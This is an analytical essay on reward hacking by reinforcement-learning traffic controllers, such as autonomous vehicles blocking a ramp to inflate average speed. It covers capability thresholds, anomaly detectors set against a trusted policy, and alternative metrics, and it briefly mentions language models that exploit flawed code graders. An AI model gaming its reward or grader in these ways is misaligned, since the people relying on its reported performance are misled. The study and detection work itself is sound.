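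The two diagnoses require different fixes. If a controller does badly on its own reward, the thing to check is its training, including the length of the delay, the number of vehicles under control, and the period over which each AV collects reward. If it does well on its reward but the other measures get worse, more training will probably worsen them further, because the controller will get better at optimizing the wrong thing.

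In a less obvious case, Carvalho's thesis began with the expectation that a merge would go more smoothly if more of the AVs were in the lane that the ramp joins. On a two-lane road without a merge, she rewarded a controller for speed, the share of AVs in that lane, and getting human drivers to leave it. The share rose from 10% to 16%, as intended, but average speed fell from 20.2 to 16.4 m/s and outflow hardly changed. She hoped that the rearrangement would make up for the lost speed once there was a merge. However, when she trained five controllers on a two-lane road with a merge, the best one had only 5% AVs in that lane, the lowest share of the five, so ranking them by lane share would have put it last. It raised speed from 10.2 to 13.1 m/s and outflow from 2,902 to 3,045 vehicles per hour.

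### Seeds, training runs and missed exploits

Cui and colleagues report very small uncertainties. The 95% interval is ±3 vehicles per hour for the human outflow and ±0.02 m/s for the speed-trained controller's average speed. In statistical tests, the probability of differences in inflow and outflow this large arising by chance was below one in a thousand.

These figures describe one controller in 100 simulations with different arrival times. An interval of ±3 from 100 simulations corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15 vehicles per hour between simulations, so the exploit does not depend on a lucky pattern of arrivals. But the intervals don't include the variation between training runs. A second controller trained on the same reward starts from different random weights and may learn something entirely different. The researchers trained three controllers for each reward and published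 the results of one. They also report that when the AVs acted separately, performance varied a lot during training and the controllers did not always reach the published results.

Keeping the best of three runs is a sensible way to show that an exploit exists. One controller that raises the metric while outflow falls is enough, and selecting by total reward favours the run that exploited the metric most. But it is a poor way to find out how often the exploit appears, because the table would be the same whether all three speed-trained controllers blocked the entrance or two of them learned to drive well and scored a little lower.

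The evidence is weaker still when a reward passes, because a similar reward may fail in another laboratory. The original Flow reward beat the human baseline on all three measures in the small merge. Carvalho started from a reward of nearly the same form, a preference for a target speed plus a penalty for short gaps, on nearly the same road, but her AVs blocked the entrance. Her simulations lasted an hour instead of 1,000 seconds, her controller chose a new action once a second instead of twice, and her training gave more weight to distant rewards. Any of these differences, or chance, could explain the different outcome.

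The discount in the first experiment can cause training to miss an exploit. If a manoeuvre lowers the score now and raises it five minutes later, the later gain counts for about 0.2% of its value, so training with these settings is unlikely to find the manoeuvre. The controller was also limited to setting the accelerations of at most five vehicles, all in a single lane of the main road. These vehicles could not change lanes or wait on the ramp. A metric may have weaknesses that such a controller cannot exploit.

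The human baseline can also be too easy to beat. Traffic in this merge is so badly jammed that a controller can keep some vehicles out and still do better than human drivers. Traffic under the controller trained on the original Flow reward moved 2.7 m/s faster than under the one trained on outflow, but 95 fewer vehicles per hour entered and 80 fewer left. Part of the extra speed may have come from keeping vehicles out, which we couldn't tell from a comparison with human traffic alone. This kind of partial exploit is easier to spot when each controller is also compared with the best available alternative.

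### Later work on merges

Researchers have since built on the result more than they have repeated it. In a follow-up study of the merge by the same Texas group, *Learning a Robust Multiagent Driving Policy for Traffic Congestion Reduction*, Zhang, Macke and colleagues (2021) kept the combination of step penalty, shared speed and exit bonus, and reported outflow and average speed for every controller. They say both measures are needed because the same outflow can come from a slow, crowded road or a fast, open one, and only the speed differs. This is the reverse of the blocking problem. In *Highway Congestion Reduction through Reinforcement Learning Based Eulerian Headway Control*, Veksler, Hornstein and colleagues (2024) treat the flaw in average speed as established and correct the metric.

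Zhang and colleagues trained 30 controllers, one for each combination of three levels of demand, five shares of AVs, and even or random placement of the AVs. They tested each in 100 simulations per condition. Because they trained only one controller per combination, the variation between identical training runs is unknown. Performance depended on the training conditions. A controller trained with a main-road demand of 1,650 vehicles per hour lost both speed and outflow when demand rose. Controllers trained with randomly placed AVs did better than those trained with evenly spaced ones, including in tests with evenly spaced AVs.

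Cui and colleagues compared their three rewards at a single level of demand, with AVs at regular intervals, so the next AV was never far behind. Random placement varies the gaps between AVs, which might make it harder for a controller to hold the entrance with one AV after another. At low demand, traffic flows freely and a controller gains little by keeping vehicles out. An evaluator running the cross-metric test should therefore include at least one level of demand high enough for human-driven traffic to jam. Zhang and colleagues chose their range of 1,600 to 2,000 vehicles per hour for that reason.

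No one seems to have published a larger repetition of the original comparison for this merge, with many training runs for each reward. Training one of Zhang and colleagues' controllers took about seven hours on an ordinary desktop processor, and evaluating it in 100 simulations took about one more. At that rate, ten runs for each of the three rewards would take about ten days on one such machine. Publishing inflow, outflow and speed for all 30 controllers, including the poor ones, would show how often training on average speed leads to a blocked entrance, and whether the original Flow reward is as safe as its single published result makes it look.

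## Repeating the test with more capable controllers

A reward that passes the test with a controller as limited as the one Cui and colleagues trained may still fail with a more capable one, because a controller learns to exploit a flaw only if it is able to and training happens to find the way. A larger network, finer control of the vehicles or longer training widens the search, so the controller may learn to exploit a flaw that earlier training missed.

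Pan and colleagues tested this by training increasingly capable controllers on nine flawed rewards, four of them for traffic. The others concerned an epidemic, insulin doses and an Atari game.

### Two roads and four flawed rewards

Both road simulations use Flow and SUMO, with IDM controlling the cars that aren't AVs. On the first road, cars, including the AVs, merge from an on-ramp onto a highway. On the second, one to four AVs drive with 10 to 20 simulated human drivers through a bottleneck with the same lane reductions as the Bay Bridge model. The policy receives the position and speed of each AV and of the cars directly ahead of and behind it, and sets each AV's acceleration.

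The researchers trained each controller with PPO on a proxy and then scored it on what they call the true reward, which combines short commutes with gentle acceleration. They repeated this with wider and deeper networks. The largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many weights as the smallest, depending on which of the four settings was tested.

They sort the flaws into three kinds. In *misweighting*, the proxy contains the right quantities in the wrong proportions. If $C$ is commute time and $A$ is acceleration, the two rewards might be

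$$R_{\text{true}} = -(C + \lambda A), \qquad R_{\text{proxy}} = -(C + \lambda' A), \qquad \lambda' < \lambda$$

so that a controller trained on the proxy pays too little for harsh acceleration. An *ontological* error replaces one quantity with another that is supposed to capture the same idea, as when average speed stands in for commute time. A *scope* error measures the right thing in too small an area or for too short a time. Pan and colleagues' example is a city that monitors speed only on its highways and thereby pushes congestion onto local streets.

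| Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall with larger networks? | Was there a sudden change in behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty on acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Too small a penalty on lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Speed monitored only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |

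Misweighting the acceleration penalty was probably harmless because stop-and-go waves cause both delay and harsh acceleration. A controller that removes the waves improves both terms of the reward, so their exact weights matter little. The lane-change penalty shows that misweighting is not always harmless, so even a reward that contains every relevant quantity needs testing.

### From merging to blocking the ramp

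The earlier example of AVs stopping on the ramp to keep the highway fast comes from the merge test in which average speed replaced commute time. Only controllers with large networks stopped the AVs there, which raised the average commute time. Controllers with small networks drove the AVs onto the highway, which slowed the cars there slightly. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, the AVs were on the main road, and the controller raised average speed by blocking the entrance. The behavior that a flawed metric produces depends on which vehicles the controller can move.

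Controllers up to a certain network size merged. Beyond that size, the proxy rose quickly while the true reward dropped. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing.

The jump may occur because a compromise between merging and stopping scores badly. An AV that moves slowly along the ramp and then merges at low speed delays the cars behind it and disrupts the highway. If both extremes score better than everything in between, training will settle on one of them, and a small increase in capability can change which one.

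Even the small networks could have blocked the ramp, because a network of any size can brake constantly by ignoring its inputs. So network size probably affected which policy training found, rather than which policies were possible. A small controller that merges properly is therefore less reassuring, since another training run or a different learning rate might lead the same network to the exploit. Pan and colleagues point out that larger networks are not always more capable, which is why they also varied other things.

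The traffic experiments also varied the precision of the controller's actions, keeping the network the same and rounding each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 1 m/s², for example, an output of 0.4 becomes zero and the car holds its speed. As the steps became finer, the true reward fell while the proxy stayed roughly constant, so someone who followed only the proxy would have concluded that precision made no difference.

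They varied training length only in the Atari game. There, the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward fell as training continued. If traffic controllers behave the same way, a reward could pass a check early in training and fail later.

### Later studies of the same merge

Three later groups have reused the merge scenario, rewarding controllers for average speed instead of commute time. They confirm that large neural networks exploit this proxy, but they leave open whether the exploitation begins at a threshold.

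Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (*Correlated Proxies*, 2024) trained controllers on the speed proxy with five random seeds and compared them with a policy that imitates human driving. The AVs again blocked the ramp. The controllers' median true reward was about −57,400, against −2,280 for the human-like policy and −930 for controllers trained on the true reward (closer to zero is better). The standard deviation across the five seeds was about 3,500, so all five must have done far worse than the human-like policy. This evidence is better than the evidence for the blocked entrance in the previous section, which came from the best of three training runs.

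*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) shortened training to save time and reports that the speed proxy still "consistently" led to the exploit. Its controllers started from a policy that had learned to copy a few runs of simulated human driving, rather than from random weights, and training on average speed still turned them into controllers that blocked the ramp. However, the paper chose the shorter training so that the exploit would still appear, because its experiments depended on the exploit, so the result can't show how little training would be enough.

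Starting training from a sensible policy can hide a flaw in the metric. In a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw an exploit only when they started training from random weights instead of a reference policy. An evaluator who only fine-tunes a well-behaved controller may therefore approve a metric that a controller trained from scratch would exploit.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, used the same merge to compare ways of restraining a controller. Their proxy and true rewards differ in only one of three terms, which is average speed in the proxy and commute time in the true reward. They report that this term has a weight of 1 in both rewards, as does acceleration, while the gap between cars has a weight of 0.1.

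None of the three repeated the comparison across network sizes. Laidlaw and colleagues and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues both used a network with four hidden layers of 512 units. It would have about 820,000 weights with the 50 inputs and 10 outputs that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give for this merge. One of the networks that Pan and colleagues considered well behaved had a single hidden layer of four units, or roughly 250 weights. The later studies therefore used networks far larger than the small controllers that merged, and nobody seems to have repeated the tests at sizes in between. They also share much of their code, so their agreement is evidence about repeated training on this simulated road, but little evidence about other roads or other models of human driving.

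The closest recent parallel is in language models that write computer programs. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that only models above a certain size exploited a flawed automatic grader, and that the exploit appeared together with measurable signs that the models could work out how the grader would judge them. This makes a similar threshold for traffic controllers a little more believable, but a network that sets accelerations does not represent a grader in this way, so the cause may well be different.

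### Why a positive correlation is not enough

A natural way to check a proxy is to see whether it rises and falls with the true reward. Pan and colleagues did this with two versions of each controller, one saved in the first 1% of training and the other when its proxy reward was highest. They ran each version 30 times and calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward across the runs.

Average speed on the merge was the only proxy that correlated negatively with the true reward. The other proxies correlated positively, but controllers still learned to exploit several of them. The correlation was usually lower for the trained controller than for the early one, though still high.

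An invented example shows how this can happen.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A, proxy | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Controller A, true reward | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Controller B, proxy | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| Controller B, true reward | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Within each controller's runs, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 1, for example because lighter traffic improves both. Training on the proxy will still select B, even though its true reward is lower in every run. This happens because the correlation is calculated across runs of one controller, while training chooses between controllers.

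The result also depends on how the vehicles are driven. On the same merge, Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between average speed and short commutes, while Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive one. The findings are compatible because Laidlaw and colleagues measured the correlation under human-like driving, where slow traffic delays everyone and speed is a fairly good sign of short commutes. When an AV parks on the ramp, highway traffic speeds up but commutes get longer.

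Recorded traffic data has the same limitation. A road authority that found a strong link between average speed and travel time in its detector records would learn that speed is a good way to monitor human drivers, but very little about what a controller trained on speed will do. A negative correlation is still reason enough to reject a metric, since the negatively correlated proxy led to the worst exploitation in Pan and colleagues' experiments.

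### Comparing a new controller with a trusted one

On a real road, the true reward may be available only occasionally or not at all. Pan and colleagues therefore asked whether a controller's actions alone could reveal that it is problematic. Their benchmark, Polynomaly, provides a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable though not optimal, and a set of unknown policies. A detector must identify which unknown policies are problematic.

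The detectors they tried work as follows on the traffic tasks. The unknown policy drives for five runs of 270 steps. Every ten steps, the detector takes the situation the AVs are in and compares two probability distributions over actions, $P$ from the unknown policy and $Q$ from the trusted one. It measures the distance between them in one of two ways:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 \text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad H(P,Q) = \tfrac12\int\left(\sqrt{dP}-\sqrt{dQ}\right)^2$$

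Here $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) and the Hellinger distance $H$ are zero when the two policies would act identically, and grow as their likely actions overlap less. The detector then scores each run by either the mean or the range (the largest minus the smallest) of its distances. A high score marks the policy as suspicious.

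The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's quality. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%.

| Task | Policies | Problematic | Mean JSD | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
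|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighting | 10 | 7 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed only near the merge | 16 | 9 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed in place of commute time | 23 | 7 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 12 | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |

When speed replaced commute time, the two detectors that use the mean did little better than chance. The 7 problematic and 16 acceptable policies form 112 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy. The two detectors ordered 59 and 62 of these pairs correctly, which gives AUROCs of 52.7% and 55.4%. The detector that uses the range ordered 80 correctly, for an AUROC of 71.4%. Even that is weak evidence with so few policies. A standard approximation gives a standard error of about 12.5 percentage points, so 71.4% is less than two standard errors above chance.

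The range was the best choice on this task and the worst on the other three traffic tasks. To pick the right detector, an evaluator would need to know in advance what kind of flaw the metric has, and an evaluator who knew that would have little need for a detector.

Pan and colleagues also report the F-1 score, which combines the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that are flagged. This score can make a detector look better than it is. On the misweighted merge reward, all three detectors scored 0.824, but flagging all ten policies would give the same score because seven of them are problematic.

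The labels also have limits. One researcher assigned them by comparing the policies' true rewards, and the benchmark leaves out ambiguous cases, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Because the labels are relative, a policy labeled problematic may still have done better than human drivers.

A more basic difficulty is that these detectors measure how much a controller differs from the trusted one, and a difference can be an improvement, such as smoother merging. The trusted policy for the speed task was the network with four hidden units, so another controller could differ from it in many harmless ways.

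*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) follows Pan and colleagues in treating detection as a search for anomalies, but its detector looks for outliers within a group of attempts at programming tasks. A traffic evaluator could similarly train several controllers on the same reward and first inspect those that drive differently from the rest. This would fail if all the controllers learned to block the ramp, as apparently happened in Laidlaw and colleagues' five runs.

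It's tempting to build the detector into training, so that the controller loses reward whenever it looks suspicious. Pan and colleagues warn that training would then search for ways around the detector too. (Penalising a controller for straying from human-like driving is a related idea with better results on this merge, and a later section covers it.)

### Choosing the capability levels

Testers should try each metric with controllers of several sizes, from a very small network to one larger than anybody currently plans to use. People will keep using a metric after controllers improve, so a test at today's size may soon be out of date. For this merge, a reasonable range would be from one layer of four units to four layers of 512. If the actions are rounded or the controller acts only once a second, the largest case is worth repeating with finer control.

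Each size needs several training runs. If the threshold depends partly on which policy the controller happens to learn, a single run at each size could misplace the threshold or miss it. As before, a controller that fails to beat the human baseline on its own reward doesn't count as a pass.

The evaluator should repeat the comparison with other measures at every controller size, because good results at three small sizes don't predict the result at a larger one. In the speed experiment, an evaluator who tested only sizes below the threshold would have seen only controllers that merged.

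Watching the simulation replays also helps, because a parked AV is obvious on screen well before anyone works out which average hides it. When there are many runs, a script can do part of the checking by counting how many vehicles from each entrance reach the exit. On a merge, this means reporting the ramp separately, since it has too few vehicles to affect the total much.

The AVs should also start in different places, including the ramp, where Cui and colleagues placed none. A report that a metric passed the test should state where the AVs started, how many the controller could move, the size of the largest network, the precision of the controller's actions, and the number of training runs at each network size.

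## Testing outflow and throughput as replacements

Cui and colleagues proposed replacing average speed with outflow. They argue that a controller that blocks the entrance is "eventually penalized" because the vehicles it keeps out are never counted as leaving. In their merge experiments, outflow did expose the controller trained on average speed. But delaying a vehicle lowers outflow only if the vehicle has not left by the end of the episode. Outflow also doesn't depend on which vehicles leave, so a controller can delay a few drivers to benefit many.

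### From exits to hours of delay

Outflow counts vehicles, while drivers care about time. The two are connected by simple bookkeeping. Let $Q(0)$ be the number of vehicles on the road or waiting to enter at the start, $D(t)$ the number scheduled to enter by time $t$, and $S(t)$ the number that have left by then. The number still travelling or waiting is

$$N(t) = Q(0) + D(t) - S(t)$$

Adding this up over an episode of length $T$ gives the total time that everyone spends travelling or waiting:

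$$\int_0^T N(t)\,dt = Q(0)\,T + \int_0^T D(t)\,dt - \int_0^T S(t)\,dt$$

If the controller cannot influence demand, the first two terms are the same for every controller, and only the last one matters. A vehicle that leaves at time $t_j$ is part of $S(t)$ from then until the end, so

$$\int_0^T S(t)\,dt = \sum_j (T - t_j)$$

Minimizing total time is therefore the same as maximizing the number of exits, with each exit weighted by the time left in the episode. In an hour-long episode, an exit after 10 minutes counts five times as much as one after 50 minutes, whereas plain outflow counts them equally.

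*Review of Road Traffic Control Strategies* (Papageorgiou, Diakaki and colleagues, 2003) derives this result for any road network whose demand does not depend on the control measures. Papageorgiou's slides *Traffic Control in Action* place "Maximization of (Early) Exit Flows" beside the minimisation of total time, but outflow as a metric does not account for how early vehicles exit.

Ignoring when vehicles leave does no harm if they leave at a steady rate. A constant rate $s$ makes the last integral $sT^2/2$, so more outflow always means less total time. A constant rate is a reasonable approximation for the merge that Cui and colleagues studied, where demand exceeds capacity throughout. Under their speed-trained controller, 179 fewer vehicles left per hour than in human traffic. At constant rates, that shortfall adds about 7 vehicle-hours of delay in each 17-minute episode.

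The same bookkeeping shows that a small gain in outflow can reduce queueing time by a much larger percentage. Papageorgiou and colleagues give the example of a ramp meter, a traffic light that limits how many vehicles join a highway from a ramp. Suppose total demand exceeds the highway's capacity by 20% and a jam at the merge would lower outflow by 5%. Without the meter, the number of waiting vehicles grows at a rate of 25% of capacity. If the meter prevents the jam, the number grows at 20% of capacity. Outflow is only about 5% higher, but the total time spent in queues, including the one on the ramp, falls by a fifth.

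A given percentage gain in outflow reduces queueing less in the Bay Bridge model. At an inflow of 3,500 vehicles per hour, the best controller that Vinitsky and colleagues trained let out 2,034 per hour, against about 1,550 in human traffic. Outflow was 31% higher, but the number of waiting vehicles grew only 25% more slowly, by about 1,470 an hour instead of 1,950. Converting a percentage gain in outflow into delay requires knowing the demand, so a report should give both the gain and the demand.

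### Vehicles held back and released in time

If a controller holds 300 vehicles for half an hour and lets them all out before the episode ends, the final count is the same as if it had never held them, even though the drivers have lost 150 vehicle-hours.

An invented example shows how the result depends on when the counting stops. Demand is 1,200 vehicles per hour in the first hour and 600 in the second, and the road can carry 1,800. One controller lets everyone straight through. The other holds the 300 vehicles that arrive between minutes 30 and 45 and releases them evenly between minutes 60 and 75. (Driving time is ignored.)

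| Episode ends after | Vehicles out, none held | Vehicles out, 300 held | Difference in outflow (vehicles per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 900 | 600 | 400 |
| 60 minutes | 1,200 | 900 | 300 |
| 75 minutes | 1,350 | 1,350 | 0 |
| 120 minutes | 1,800 | 1,800 | 0 |

An evaluation that stops after an hour shows the second controller losing a quarter of the outflow, but the difference disappears if the evaluation runs 15 minutes longer.

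Veksler and colleagues object that throughput is sensitive to the length of the simulation, because a later increase can make up for a temporary decrease. They add that this requires a run long enough to include periods when demand is below capacity. Without such a period, the road has no spare capacity to make up for the lost exits.

Outflow is therefore a better metric for a merge under constant overload than for a whole rush hour, when demand falls towards the end. In the extreme case, where an episode runs until the last vehicle has left, every controller that empties the road in that time has let out the same number of vehicles, however long the journeys took.

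Counting exits during only part of an episode can also inflate outflow, because the count can include vehicles that a controller held back earlier. Vinitsky and colleagues ran each test for 1,000 seconds and calculated outflow over the last 500, which sensibly leaves out the start, when the road is still filling up. But with a demand of 1,000 vehicles per hour, a controller that let nobody through in the first half and everybody in the second would show an outflow of 2,000 vehicles per hour.

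An outflow above demand is a warning that this has happened. The trick would not have worked at the inflows of 2,400 and 3,500 that Vinitsky and colleagues emphasise, because the bottleneck had no spare capacity for vehicles stored earlier.

### Closing the ramp

In the merge network of Cui and colleagues, the ramp supplies only 200 of the 2,200 vehicles scheduled per hour, so closing it lowers outflow by at most 200 vehicles per hour. If the main road's outflow increases by more than that because no merging vehicles disturb its traffic, total outflow rises even though every driver on the ramp is stuck.

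Closing the ramp could plausibly produce a higher outflow than Cui and colleagues' best controller. They put the capacity of a real highway lane at 2,250 vehicles per hour, so an undisturbed main road might carry its whole demand. Allowing for vehicles still on the road at the end, outflow would be roughly 1,900 vehicles per hour, about 100 more than their best controller achieved. After 1,000 seconds, about 56 drivers would be waiting on or behind the ramp, and none from the ramp would have arrived. This is an inference from the published numbers, and direct evidence, such as a replay of a closed ramp, is missing.

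Weighting the exits by time would not solve this. An hour's wait for one driver adds as much to total time as a minute's wait for each of sixty drivers. If letting the ramp traffic in delays everyone else by more than it saves the people on the ramp, closing the ramp also lowers total time. Whether this is manipulation depends on the true objective; it is if the designers want short journeys for everyone who wants to travel. Cui and colleagues mention minimising the longest delay of any vehicle, to prevent starvation, as another objective, but they concentrate on outflow.

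Whether a controller learns to hold back ramp traffic depends on which vehicles it controls. The AVs in this merge drive only on the main road, so they cannot directly stop a car on the ramp. They might still keep ramp vehicles waiting by forming a tight, fast stream, because the two roads have equal priority and, when two vehicles reach the junction at the same time, the slower one yields. The published outflow of 1,804 vehicles per hour doesn't rule this out, since it is less than the main road's demand alone. Where AVs also start on the ramp, as in the experiments of Pan and colleagues, a controller can block the ramp by stopping one car.

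A learned ramp meter has the most direct means of influencing outflow. *Expert Level control of Ramp Metering based on Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trained a controller in simulation for 29 on-ramps along 33 kilometres of Interstate 210 in southern California. Every 32 seconds, the controller set a rate for each ramp, and its reward was the total outflow over the previous 32 seconds. It performed about as well as ALINEA, a conventional rule that adjusts the inflow to keep traffic density near a target, and a version trained with a modified method did better. This reward gives no credit for spreading the waiting fairly among the ramps.

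Other ramp-metering studies include the queue in the objective or set hard limits on it. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Ramp Metering* (2020) combines speed in the merging area with a penalty on ramp queue length. Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Model Predictive Control for Highway Ramp Metering*, penalize the controller for exceeding a maximum number of queued vehicles. Gomes, in *Optimization and Microsimulation of On-ramp Metering for Congested Freeways*, computes metering plans under hard limits on the queues.

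The weights in such a reward determine how much waiting it allows. In *Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward adds three speeds, each as a fraction of free-flow speed, with weights that total 3, and subtracts the ramp queue as a fraction of the ramp's storage space, with a weight of 1. Raising all three speeds by 30% of free-flow speed therefore offsets the penalty for a ramp that is 90% full. A much heavier penalty begins at 90%, though according to the paper it discourages overflow but does not guarantee preventing it.

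Queue length is also different from waiting time. A ramp with 20 cars on it may empty every two minutes or not at all.

### Outflow as a training reward

Even where outflow is a fair metric, it can be a difficult reward because of the delay between an action and the exits it causes. Vinitsky and colleagues gave all the AVs in the Bay Bridge model, between 20 and 200 of them, the same reward at each step, which was the number of vehicles that had just left divided by 50. An AV that enters the bottleneck gets no reward attributable to that decision for at least 20 steps of 2.5 seconds each, or 50 seconds. Once the bottleneck has jammed, a single AV that waits hardly lowers the inflow, so training produces little evidence that waiting is worthwhile.

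Learning is difficult because a policy that starts holding vehicles back has much more to lose than to gain. A good controller scored about 10 per AV, compared with a little over 8 when the vehicles drove into the bottleneck without pausing and less than 2 when they mostly stood still. The researchers trained 35 controllers for each setting and kept the best. Most runs reached a good policy with 10% AVs, but training became very unstable with 40%.

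AVs also had a reason to stay on the road too long, since each one collected the shared reward only until it left. Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate this with two vehicles that each decide whether to go or wait. The first number in each cell is vehicle 1's reward.

| | Vehicle 2 goes | Vehicle 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 goes | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Vehicle 1 waits | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |

If both vehicles go, they cause congestion and each gets a reward of 1. If only one goes, traffic flows well, but that vehicle has left by the time the reward arrives, and the one that waited gets 2. If both wait, neither gets anything. Both waiting is still a weak Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither vehicle can gain by changing only its own choice, because a vehicle that went alone would leave before the reward arrived.

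To fix this, the researchers sent vehicles back to the entrance after they left, so that they kept collecting rewards. The researchers turned this off for the tests, in case the controllers had learned to exploit the loop. When each AV drove itself, Cui and colleagues avoided the same problem with the step penalty and exit bonus described earlier.

At small intersections, the delay before an exit is rewarded is short enough to cause little trouble. Yan and Wu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Autonomy Intersections*, removed the traffic lights and rewarded AVs for the number of exits minus five times the number of collisions. After the last intersection, a vehicle drives the remaining 100 metres in about 8 seconds at the speed limit. Rewards count 1% less for each half-second step, so its exit still counts for about 86% of its full value. By the same calculation, an exit on the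 I-696 road counted for less than 1%.

The AVs learned to let groups of vehicles through from each direction in turn, much as a traffic light does, although the reward did not specify this behavior. With a third to a half of the vehicles automated, throughput came close to that of the best signal timing the researchers could find. In the example they show in detail, the AVs let larger groups through from the busier road, but traffic kept moving on both roads.

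Starving one road would have had little benefit in these tests. Demand was at most 1,000 vehicles per hour in each lane, roughly half of what a lane can carry, so closing one road would have left the intersection idle much of the time. If one road had enough traffic to fill the intersection by itself, closing the other would not reduce total exits and would save the time lost at each change of direction. Yan and Wu excluded inflows too high for the intersection to serve, which is reasonable when the aim is to learn good control, but a test for starvation must include such inflows.

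Their simulation also drops any vehicle that cannot enter because of congestion, so a controller can't hold vehicles outside and make up for the lost exits later. But this makes demand depend on the controller, so exits no longer determine total time. A controller that causes 50 vehicles to be dropped removes their waiting time along with their exits. Anyone comparing delays in such a simulation has to add the dropped vehicles back in.

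The time weighting can also get lost in a derivation. *Demonstration-guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Coordinated Ramp Metering and Perimeter Control* (2023) starts from average travel time and rewrites it using the number of vehicles that have entered minus the number still running. This difference is the cumulative number of completed trips, so adding it up over all steps counts an early trip many times and a late one only a few times. The next line replaces the cumulative number with the trips completed within each step, which counts every trip once. The two sums are not equal in general, and the resulting reward is throughput with no time weighting.

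Discounting restores some preference for early exits during training, but on a very different scale from total time. At a discount of 1% per half-second step, an exit that comes a minute later counts for only 30% as much. With the weights that correspond to total time, an exit delayed by a minute at the start of a 50-minute episode would count for 98% as much. Heavy discounting discourages pointless holding, but it also discourages the holding that metering requires, whose benefit comes several minutes later.

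The bottleneck and intersection studies tested their controllers more widely than the 2018 benchmarks did. Vinitsky and colleagues varied the inflow, the share of AVs and lane changing. They also compared the AVs with an ALINEA traffic light, which the AVs matched at a share of 40%. Yan and Wu used 16 combinations of inflow, with ten runs each, and compared their controllers with three kinds of signal control and a simple priority rule. Well-tuned traffic lights are harder to beat than jammed human traffic, but these comparisons all use total outflow, which would not reveal a starved approach.

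### What to report beside outflow

The evaluator should report each approach's outflow as a share of its demand, so that a closed ramp shows up as 0 out of 200 even when the total looks excellent. Ideally, the evaluator should also vary the ramp's demand. Zhang and colleagues kept it at 200 in all their tests, and at that level closing the ramp loses few exits. At 600, closing it would lose three times as many.

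On roads with several exits, the breakdown should include destinations. Papageorgiou and colleagues point out that a jam that reaches back past an off-ramp also traps drivers who wanted to leave before the bottleneck. A controller could delay these drivers while improving the flow at the far end of the road.

The longest wait shows how unevenly a controller distributes the delay. In the two-hour example above, 300 drivers each waited half an hour. If the controller had released vehicles in order of arrival, exits would have occurred at the same times, but 750 drivers would have shared the 150 vehicle-hours of delay and nobody would have waited more than 15 minutes. Outflow and total time are identical in both cases, so only the individual waits distinguish them.

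The wait should start at a vehicle's scheduled entry time, and the statistic should include vehicles still waiting when the episode ends, counting their wait so far. Otherwise it leaves out drivers stuck on a closed ramp. Because one unusually long wait can determine the maximum, the 95th percentile is a useful second figure.

Finally, the evaluator should repeat the comparison with several episode lengths. One episode should end while demand is still above capacity, one soon after the peak, and one after human-driven traffic would have cleared. If a controller looks poor in the first and normal in the last, it has probably delayed vehicles and released them later. Outflow is nearly useless for the longest episode, so the evaluator should use the sum of $T - t_j$ instead. Computing it takes only the exit times, which the simulator already records, and at fixed demand a difference of 150 between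 two controllers means 150 vehicle-hours of delay.

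## Counting the vehicles that wait to enter

An evaluator can correct the average speed metric instead of replacing it. Veksler and colleagues measure each vehicle's time from its scheduled entry, so a vehicle waiting outside the simulated road counts as having a speed of zero. This removes the advantage of blocking the entrance. The corrected metric has its own weaknesses, which come from how it averages over vehicles and treats those still waiting when the run ends.

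### Starting the clock at the scheduled entry

For vehicle $i$, let $L^{(i)}$ be the distance it covers on the simulated road, $T_s^{(i)}$ its scheduled entry time, $T_f^{(i)}$ the time it leaves, and $T_{\text{sim}}$ the end of the run. Its corrected speed is

$$\bar v^{(i)} = \frac{L^{(i)}}{\min\left(T_f^{(i)},\,T_{\text{sim}}\right) - T_s^{(i)}}$$

Suppose a car waits 72 seconds to enter a 700-metre road and then drives its length in 28 seconds, at 25 m/s. Its corrected speed is 700 metres divided by 100 seconds, or 7 m/s. A car that enters on time and drives at 7 m/s has the same corrected speed, and both cars reach the end 100 seconds after their scheduled entry.

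The rule also works for a single moment. In the earlier 700-metre illustration, five vehicles at 25 m/s looked much better than twenty at 7 m/s. If the other fifteen are waiting outside and count as 0 m/s, the average over all twenty is 6.25 m/s, slightly worse than the crowded road's 7 m/s.

Dividing the total distance by the total time, including time spent waiting to enter, gives a rough estimate of how the correction would change the merge results published by Cui and colleagues.

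| Controller | Published average speed (m/s) | Estimate with waits included (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 7.27 | 3.4 |
| Trained on average speed | 19.34 | 2.4 |
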